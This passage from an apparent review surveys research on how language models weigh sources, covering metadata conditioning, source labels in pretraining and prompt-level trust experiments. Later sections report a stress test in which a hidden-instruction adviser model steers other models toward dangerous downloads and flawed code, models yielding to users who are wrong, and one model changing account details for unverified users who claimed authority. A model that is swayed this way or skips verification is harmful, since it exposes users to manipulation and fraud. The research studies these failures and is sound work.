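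It doesn't always take many passages to teach a model a false story, either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on Facebook posts that greatly exaggerated arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts made up 100 passages, less than 2% of the training text. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The model learned the story even though the source was informal. The experiment can't show whether it would have learned more from a newspaper, because no newspaper in the experiment made the same claim.

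### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would combine the two designs. Researchers could invent several hundred institutions and give some a good record, some a bad record and some no record, by adding other documents that confirm or contradict their claims. They would then train the model on new claims from each group, with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 varied documents per claim. For half the claims, they would add an equal number of documents in which a rival institution contradicts the claim. They would train other copies of the model on the same text with the institutions' names swapped, so that differences between the groups could not come from the claims or their wording.

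If records matter only when there are few documents, Slocum's results were largely due to the number of documents. If records matter only when there is a rival, competition is more important than Krasheninnikov's results suggest. If institutions with good records do no better than those with none, the strange result with the unseen tag reflected a general pattern. The researchers should also show the model, in other text, that claims with certain warnings turn out to be false, and then add such warnings to some of the documents. That would test whether Slocum's warnings failed because the model had never learned to use them.

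The test should include both direct questions and tasks that depend on the claims. On some subjects, the less reliable institutions should outnumber the reliable ones, because otherwise a model that follows the majority would seem to have learned whom to trust.

Fine-tuning experiments could answer most of these questions, but not whether the effect matters in pretraining, where a source's record is scattered over billions of pages. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, notes that models often don't see several documents together, let alone several on the same subject. Both Krasheninnikov's and Li's groups list the lack of a large-scale test among their limitations. Such a test would require pretraining at least two models on the same ordinary text, with claims from the invented institutions scattered through it. The institutions that were reliable in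 one model's text would be unreliable in another's. Each institution's name would also have to stay attached to its claims, but the way developers usually prepare web pages often separates them.

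## What changes when the source is written into the training data?

Keeping a source's name attached to its claims takes little work. FineWeb already stores each page's web address in a separate field, so a developer only has to paste the address in front of the text before training. Researchers call this *metadata conditioning*. Several groups have pretrained models this way, rather than using fine-tuning as a substitute.

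### Predicting text from a known source

An ordinary language model learns P(text), the probability of a piece of text whoever wrote it. A model that sees the source first learns P(text | source). The penalty for each token changes only slightly:

penalty = −log p(actual next token | source, all the tokens before it)

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple equation that relates the two. A model without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, so its prediction is in effect a weighted average:

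p(next token | text so far) = the sum, over all sources, of p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

In the earlier spinach example, averaging over the textbook and the forum gave the steady amount a probability of 0.775. If a label names the textbook as the source, the model can use 0.95 instead.

Without a source label, the person writing the prompt also influences the model's guess about the source. Castillo and colleagues warn that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode". A patient who words her question like a forum post might therefore get the kind of answer people give on forums.

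Steering a large language model with source labels goes back to *CTRL*, by Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019). They trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text that began with a "control code", such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or the topic of a Reddit forum. A user could then steer the model by choosing a code. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider if given the code for horror stories, and wrote a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 if given the code for reviews.

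Much of the training text also began with its web address, and users could invent new ones. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. But the first story had Bush meeting Tony Blair in September 2007, after Blair had left office, and the third had Trump and Theresa May meeting for the first time in 2018, though they had met the year before. The addresses led the model to write in a news style and name the right presidents, but the stories still contained false claims.

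The same model can work backwards from a text to its likely source, using Bayes' theorem:

P(source | text) is proportional to P(text | source) × P(source)

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior probability because the actual proportions in the training data favoured the largest sources too much. The model ranked Reddit's science forum among the three most likely sources for both "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon". People argue about both claims in the same places, so a source may rank highly for a sentence only because someone there is disputing it. The researchers state that neither the model nor these rankings measure whether a claim is true.

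### Learning from less text

CTRL used labels to control a model's output. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels also help a model learn. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, but didn't penalise the model for failing to predict the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

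A MeCo model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. A standard model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less text to get the same score. The researchers trained each model only once, but they found improvements at three other model sizes and with two other text collections.

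The unlabelled last stage was essential. A model that saw site names throughout training averaged only 50.3% when the researchers tested it without them. It had learned to depend on information that most users wouldn't supply.

Naming a site when using the model could also change its answers. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia website, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. When Gao and colleagues gave the model Wikipedia's address and let it write freely, its text was less toxic.

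Inventing a web address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the MeCo model's average, from 56.7% to 57.2%, but barely affected the standard model. These sites had never published anything, so the MeCo model can't have been relying on their record. Presumably it had learned that addresses containing words like "fact" and "quiz" tend to come before questions with correct answers. But anyone can register a name like that, including an unreliable source.

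The site names didn't have to be meaningful during training. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with its own fixed random string, and the average was still 56.7%. The benefit seems to have come from marking which documents came from the same site. A random string can't carry the reputation a site has in other people's writing, although the model could still learn what that site's own pages are like.

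### Which labels help?

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on educational web pages from FineWeb, mixing labelled and unlabelled text throughout. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Broad labels for a page's quality or for its topic and format did not reduce the number of tokens needed, and adding them to the web address cancelled the address's benefit.

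This saving appeared only when the researchers put five worked examples before each test question. With the examples, the model trained on addresses averaged 47.8% and the standard model 46.7%. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried the MeCo method and found no improvement over standard training. They suggest that differences in the text, the models or the testing software may explain this. The benefit of labels is therefore less dependable than one would conclude from a single saving of 33% or 40%.

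A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that labels for quality and topic can help if they are detailed enough. The broad quality label had only three levels, while the detailed one was a two-digit score. The broad topic labels came from a fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format, while another language model wrote the detailed ones freely. The table shows average scores on nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens, with only an empty label before each test item.

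| Label in front of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Broad quality score | 46.6% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7% |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1% |

All these differences are small, but the full address did better than either of its parts, which suggests that the site's name and the rest of the address provide different information. The last part of an address often summarises the page, as "warfarin-and-your-diet" would, so the model can predict some of the text by copying words from the address. This lowers its training penalty without teaching it anything about the source.

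The result for the five meaningless tokens is harder to interpret. They were the same for every document, so they contained no information about any particular document. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to them varied with the quality of the text, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality.

Labels can also go after the text, where the model has to predict them. With detailed topic labels in that position, a model matched the standard one after training on 80 billion tokens. Other researchers have added document identifiers to training text so that a model can cite the documents it learned from.

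### Less practice at inferring the source

Labels may also have the drawback suggested by Freeburg's example of chapter headings, which is that they give a model less reason to infer the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial grammars, so they knew exactly which rules had produced each string.

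Their strings came from a five-step process. At each step, the researchers picked one of two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. A full label was five tokens that identified these choices. They trained some models with no labels and others with one, three or all five of the tokens added to half the strings. They then gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

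| Label tokens shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given a five-token prompt, the model trained on full labels never produced a grammatical string. Higuchi and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models' internal states showed which rules had been chosen. After a short prompt, the probes did little better than chance on models trained with three or five label tokens, but better on the model trained without labels. Most of this gap disappeared with prompts of 50 or 100 tokens.

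The weighted average in Castillo's equation helps explain why. To continue an unlabelled string, a model must infer the grammar and then predict what that grammar would produce. A label removes the need to infer the grammar, so labelled strings give the model more practice at predicting from a known grammar and less at inferring it. The extra practice helps when a long prompt makes the grammar obvious, but a short prompt leaves the grammar uncertain, so the model can't make good use of what it has learned about each grammar.

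The models' average penalty on unlabelled strings was almost the same whatever labels they had seen, so a developer who looked only at that number would miss the problem. Partial labels also raised accuracy by a few percentage points with longer prompts, while full labels gave no clear benefit at any prompt length.

Unlike a string from one of Higuchi's 32 grammars, a web page can reveal a lot about its writer in a single word, such as "anticoagulation". *Beyond URLs* reports that probes found more information about a text's author and quality in models trained with web addresses than in the standard model. This is consistent with Higuchi's result, because the probes read the model's state after as many as 100 tokens, by which point the models in the grammar experiment had mostly recovered. The five worked examples that Fan's first group needed may have helped in the same way, by giving the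 model more text from which to infer the kind of source it was continuing.

Labels may therefore make a model better at recognising the source of a full page but worse at interpreting a short question, such as a patient's ten-word question about spinach.

### Facts worth storing

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how many facts a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and measured the stored information in bits. One bit records the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Models stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

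The researchers then diluted the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the same person would rarely appear twice. The model still trained on each useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful facts could fall to a twentieth of what it had been without the junk. Even when it trained on each useful fact 300 times, it stored only a third as much as a model trained on the facts 100 times without junk.

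Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography recovered much of the lost capacity. With 100 encounters per fact, capacity was half of what it had been without junk, compared with a twentieth when the token was missing. With 300 encounters, it matched the capacity reached after 100 encounters without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. They argue that if every document carried its site's name, a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

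But the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones. The researchers generated both from the same templates, and the important difference was that the useful facts came up again. Storing a fact lowers the penalty later only if the fact recurs, so the token in effect marked which facts were worth storing. When the junk repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a token.

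A website that repeated a false claim about spinach on hundreds of pages would also be full of recurring information, so a model that had learned to store what such sites publish would remember the claim better. The experiment therefore shows that a label can affect how much a model learns from a source, but not that the model can use a label to avoid learning falsehoods.

### Does the model trust the better source?

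A model trained with web addresses in its training data learns faster, and it gives better answers when a user names a good website. Neither result shows that the model believes reliable sources more, because neither shows what it will say when no one names a source.

A model trained with source addresses may learn precisely what the textbook and the forum each recommend about spinach, but when a patient names no source, its answer also depends on how much it relies on each. Training with addresses could leave that reliance unchanged or make the model better at reproducing the forum's mistakes. The patient can get the textbook's answer by putting a textbook publisher's address before her question, but that requires her to judge the source herself.

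Stronger steering can even make an answer more confident than its source. Fan and colleagues let a model predict each token twice, once with the label and once without, and then exaggerated the difference:

p(token without label) × (p(token with label) ÷ p(token without label))^γ

The researchers mostly set γ to 1.5. In the spinach example, this would raise the probability of the steady amount from 0.775 without a label to about 0.98, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. But the textbooks recommend a steady amount only 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the result is no longer a faithful probability.

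Very few of these experiments measured truthfulness. Gao and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The MeCo model scored 38.5% without an address, compared with 35.2% for the standard model. However, two other standard models each scored 37.8%, one trained on 50% more text and the other on more strictly filtered text. Most of the improvement may therefore reflect better learning in general. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the correctness, coherence and relevance of their models' writing on health and history, but they did so to compare ways of steering the model.

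Later work has used more realistic labels but has not tested trust directly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights whose developers put each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while a DeepSeek model more than three times its size scored 27.0%. But the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the labels. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models change their answers almost as much for unreliable sources as for reliable ones. So even a model that can use a source label to imitate a website may not use it to decide what to believe.

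*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports the closest test of facts. The researchers pretrained models on news articles, with or without each article's web address, country and continent at the start. They asked the models questions whose correct answers differ by country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each of 1,700 questions in two versions, each with a different country named before it, and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

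Both kinds of model saw the country in the prompt, so only their training differed. With 1 billion weights, the model trained with labels switched correctly on 7.8% of the pairs, and the model trained without them on 6.0%. With 3 billion weights, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. Labels therefore helped the models connect facts with the places where they are true, but making the model larger helped much more. In separate tests of how well the models predicted news text, the web address alone gave nearly all the benefit. When the researchers left out a continent's news, the model predicted text from that continent less well, with or without labels.

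This is better evidence that labels can affect which facts a model produces than an average test score would be. But British and American answers can both be true, each in its own country, whereas the textbook and the forum contradict each other about spinach. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the same method with other labels, including the type of source.

Source labels in the training data might still teach a model which sources to trust. In Krasheninnikov's experiments on implicit meta-learning, a tag at the start of each definition affected how much the model later learned from it, and a web address at the start of each document might have the same effect. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models on the same conflicting claims from reliable and unreliable websites, include the addresses in only one model's text, and then question both models without naming a source. Mukherjee's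 models could never switch answers when no source was named, because the two versions of each question differed only in the country. But a question about warfarin has the same right answer with or without an address, so if the model trained on addresses gave that answer more often, it would have learned something about which sources to trust.

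## How well do models weigh sources named in the prompt?

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a patient's question about warfarin, the pages it finds go into its prompt, often with their addresses, so it only has to give a textbook more weight than a forum.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families weigh sources named in the prompt. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The tables in each pair differed in a single fact, such as someone's nationality. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Each model saw both tables and chose between two answers, A and B.

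The researchers measured how far the sources shifted the model's choice:

preference score = P(A | both tables, with sources) − P(A | both tables, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.80 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the score is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. The subtraction removes any preference for A unrelated to its source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because a table's position can affect the answer.

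All 13 models preferred a fact with any kind of source to one without a source. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

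This ranking is sensible for many facts, but neither answer was correct, so the scores can't show whether a model gave each source the right weight. The models also tended to choose between the tables when there was no reason to prefer either. When Schuster and colleagues named no sources and added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the models gave that option an average probability below 10%.

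A model's stated preferences between sources imperfectly predict its actual ones. The researchers compared the two in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger. In 38, the two were opposed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people over facts from older people, but rated older people more credible when asked directly.

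### The same table twice

Repetition easily reversed the models' ranking of a government source above social media. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against social media in three ways. When two users each supplied the same conflicting table, the preference score moved towards social media by an average of 34 points, and every model sided with the users. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the score moved by only 6 points, although the evidence was the same. When one user's table appeared twice, the score moved by 30 points.

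The second copy of one user's table added no evidence, but the models seem to have responded mainly to how often the text appeared, much as people do. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced this effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together, this training and an instruction about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 46 points to 10 in contests between a government table and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The only sources used in training were newspapers and named individuals, so what the model learned also applied to other kinds of source.

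A search system could also delete identical pages before the model saw them, but it couldn't tell reworded copies from independent reports.

Some newer models can distinguish repeated evidence from separate evidence if the prompt says where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that repeating a report changed the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 2 points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same evidence changed them by 6 points, and giving that speaker separate evidence changed them by a further 59. The separate evidence had an effect of 75 points in GPT-5.4 and 42 in GPT-6 Sol. However, these prompts described how each report had reached the model, which a page of search results seldom does.

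### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

A model may identify a source as unreliable and still repeat its claims. Gustaf Ahdritz and Anat Kleiman designed *The SMeL Test* to detect this. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and gave each document a matching web address. In one task, the prompt contained one untrustworthy document, 15 irrelevant pages and an instruction to ignore unreliable sources. Only the untrustworthy document answered the question, so the model should have responded "I don't know."

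The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and several Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy answer nearly every time, yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did best, but larger versions of Gemma and Llama did no better than smaller ones.

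The models did much better when a good source contradicted the bad one. In one example, an encyclopedia article gave an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalled reading that it was $9.5 billion. The models could therefore take the source into account to some extent, but often failed to when they had only one answer to copy.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) reports that a passage's relevance to the question strongly predicted whether most models of that period sided with it, while its readability and range of vocabulary did not. This may explain the result of the first SMeL task, in which the only relevant page was the one the model was supposed to ignore.

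The gap persists in later models on a different task. Pradhan and Goley gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one case, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. The analyst's 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, ran from 48.97% to 49.03%. That width of 0.06 percentage points was impossible with a sample of 2,400 customers, which should give an interval about 4 points wide.

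Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved towards the analyst:

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Reliance runs from 0 (the model followed the others) to 1 (it followed the analyst). Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still estimated 52–55%, a reliance of 0.82 to 0.91.

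When the models reviewed such a claim on its own, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But they also criticised every valid claim and rarely spotted an impossible figure in a marketing example, so the high rate is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The researchers also used probes to examine the internals of two of the models. The probes could distinguish valid from impossible numbers when a model read the claim alone, but did hardly better than chance when it read all four sources. These two models may therefore have failed to check the numbers in the conversation, rather than checking them and ignoring the result.

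Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions to verify the statistics produced only general scepticism, but in their results two models became more discerning when given a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The checklist lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.39 and on valid ones by 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.04. Both models still relied on the impossible statistics to some extent. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo rely more on both kinds.

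### Misjudging a source or not using the judgment

A model that gives an unreliable news site too much weight may have misjudged the site, or judged it correctly but failed to use that judgment. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues introduced a test, Learn2Discern, that separates these two failures. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what number a named news site gave, and asked again. The site's number was the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability, according to combined ratings from several organisations.

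The researchers compared trials with the same question and the same degree of error. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting numbers that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at using the source.

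Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the organisations' ratings. Changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the organisations' ratings. So the models misjudged many sites and also did not fully use their own judgments. Even the 0.46 may overstate how much models normally use such judgments, because these models had their ratings in context when they answered.

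These results don't necessarily contradict the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, because the tests differed. Schuster's models compared broad kinds of source side by side, with nothing else to separate the answers, while Ashkinaze's models saw one news site at a time and already had their own answer. Some of the numbers were also so wrong that a model with relevant knowledge should reject them from any source. A model may therefore distinguish a government agency from an anonymous user and still treat a careful newspaper much like a careless one.

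### When the prompt gives a track record

A model doesn't need to know a source's reputation if the prompt says how often the source has been right. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios in which two sources could contradict each other. One source had been right on seven of eight earlier occasions and the other on four of eight. The researchers asked each model which record was better and, in a separate prompt, which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured the change:

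swap effect = P(chooses B | B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B | A's source has the better record)

If the records are a fair measure of accuracy and the reports don't otherwise differ, the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other a ratio of 1, so the better source's claim has a probability of 0.875. A model that always picked the more probable claim would have a swap effect of 100 points, and one that picked each claim as often as its probability would have an effect of 75. The table shows six of the 13 models. Its last column gives the effect of making the reports rest on separate evidence instead of the same evidence.

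| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records but responded strongly to separate evidence, so its problem wasn't a general failure to weigh reports. GPT-6 Sol did the opposite here, although it responded to separate evidence in the simpler comparison of repeated reports. A model's response to one cue is therefore a poor guide to its response to another, or even to the same cue in a different arrangement.

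A model may also need less understanding to identify the better record than these percentages suggest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but reproduced both sources' exact scores only 55% of the time. In the main set of scenarios, it never identified equal records as equal.

The models' neglect of records was partly reversible. Restating the relevant facts raised the swap effect from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the same facts into a structured record made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. Knowing which source was better had not been enough to make these two models use that information. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to the records after any of these changes.

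### The kind of claim and how it arrives

A source's good record on one subject may not lead models to trust it on another. In the river-forecast experiment from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan gave six models 20 weeks of forecasts by two villagers, one right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The villagers then explained local events, such as a fever blamed on either goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. On a credibility scale of 0 to 100, five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster supported it than when the other villager did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

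The models already gave spiritual explanations almost no credence, which could account for some of this gap. Guan therefore told them to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models but disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B. In the original setting, all six models also gave less weight to the better forecaster's natural explanations if he credited his forecasts to a river spirit rather than a measuring post. His record was the same in both cases, so the models were using his account of how he had achieved it.

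Guan also compared models with people, using data from an earlier experiment on the credibility of vague New Age statements. People rated the statements 4.34 out of 7 when they came from a scientist and 3.69 when they came from a spiritual leader. Most models favoured the spiritual leader, but they generally favoured the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary. The models seem to have rated the statements by how well the speaker suited the wording, rather than by how likely he was to know.

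The words that introduce a claim can change its effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a statement was, then gave them another piece of information, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less with "Someone said that". In several set-ups, this wording also made more estimates move in the wrong direction, so the smaller shifts may not be just a reasonable discount for hearsay.

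Turkish speakers choose between two past-tense endings partly according to how they know about an event, which allows a direct comparison between people and models. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, found that native speakers used *-DI* more after a trustworthy source and *-mIş* more after an untrustworthy one. In ten language models, the effect was unstable and often reversed. Some models strongly preferred one ending or failed to follow the instructions, so the models' results may partly reflect difficulty with the task rather than with judging sources.

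### Hidden motives

A knowledgeable adviser may still intend to mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, look for a safe download among dangerous websites, choose a genuine bargain among online listings, or select code that repaired a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the best choice and had hidden instructions either to recommend it or to steer the model away from it.

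Without advice, the models succeeded in about 70% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, while bad advice lowered it by an average of 41 percentage points. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, the models rated the bad ones −0.47 on average and the good ones 0.54. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from models failing to use a judgment they were able to make, although they may not have recognised every bad recommendation. With only 24 different tasks, the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

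The researchers tried to repair this with a program that keeps the adviser's words away from the model's own reasoning. It uses separate prompts to extract the recommended action, have the model value it, and find out what the model would do without advice. If the value is *v*, the program takes (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 as the probability of such a value from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*) ÷ 2 as the probability from a malicious one. It applies Bayes' theorem and then moves its trust part of the way towards the result:

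new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |*v*| × (Bayesian result − old trust)

When the model's choice differs from the adviser's, the program follows the adviser only if this trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate without help.

The program raised success under bad advice by an average of 36 points, while warning the models that advice might be manipulative raised it by 18. But the program also reduced success under good advice by 17 points, partly because of its settings. Trust starts at 0.5. If a model values good advice at 0.54, the average, one update raises trust only to about 0.57. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would still ignore the adviser. In tasks with a single decision, the program therefore gets much of its protection by ignoring all but the most convincing advice.

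Models may use speakers' motives better when the situation is simple. According to Robinson and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models could respond well to speakers' incentives in controlled examples but did worse with realistic material such as online advertisements.

### Pressure from the user

The user is also a source, and a model that never gives way to users can't learn from their corrections. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. They measured how well each model distinguished the two cases:

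discrimination = z(share of right users it gives way to) − z(share of wrong users it gives way to)

Here z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that gives way to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong scores about 1.7. A model that gives way to 95% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong scores only 0.8, although it accepts more of the valid corrections.

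GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and deferred to users who were wrong at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B deferred at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its responses varied too little to score reliably.

Five of the seven models were more likely to give way when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The user never said what the textbook contained, and the models couldn't look it up. The books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have become better at telling the users apart. More forceful wording usually had little additional effect, but it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

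Models that gave way in conversation didn't necessarily do so when they had to act. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-service agents and could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never broke this rule. Ministral 3B broke it in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. This task may have been easier for the five models because the rule clearly specified which evidence counted, whereas in the first experiment they had to decide for themselves.

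Telling models to change an answer only for a good reason mainly made them less willing to change it, even when the user was right. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted correct ones from 99% to 38%.

### When the label counts for too much

A model can also rely on a source so heavily that it neglects the evidence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), by Khan and colleagues, reports that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to prevent this.

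Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that check claims against web pages. Each page had a trust label, such as "high" or "low." The researchers swapped those two labels but left every page's text and address the same. They thought the swap should change a model's confidence and how readily it searched further, but not its verdict on whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

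Confidence and searching nearly always changed as intended. But swapping the labels also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in models based on Alibaba's Qwen3, and up to 50% in Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. Telling the models that labels shouldn't affect the verdict usually made this worse. The instructions also advised them to search further when all the evidence came from poor sources, which probably encouraged them to withhold a verdict.

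Some of these changes were sensible. Most were switches to or from "not enough information". Su and colleagues count such switches as errors because the text hasn't changed, but a fact-checker who learns that her only source is unreliable has good reason to stop endorsing the claim.

Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" are harder to defend. In one model, 74% of them happened when the swap lowered the labels of all the trusted pages together. Trusting the same evidence less could justify doubt, but it couldn't turn support for a claim into evidence against it. On the researchers' main set of claims, such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts.

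Training can make a model rely more on source labels without rewarding it for doing so. After Su and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights by rewarding correct verdicts, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. All of the increase came from switches to or from "not enough information", since reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The labels also helped predict the correct verdict in training, because every training claim with a low-trust source was false.

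The researchers tried to weaken the link between labels and verdicts by training models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarding the same verdict both times. In a model with 4 billion weights, this reduced label-driven changes in verdict by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-weight model.

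## Can a model say where it got a piece of information?

The fact-checking models could at least see which page each piece of evidence came from. A patient who asks a chatbot about warfarin may see only a confident sentence of advice about spinach, and want to know where it came from. The chatbot's task depends on how it got the advice. If it learned the advice in training, it has to name a document it no longer has. If the advice came up earlier in the conversation, it has to work out whether it or the patient said it. If the advice came from a web page it fetched, it has to point to that page.

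### Naming a training document

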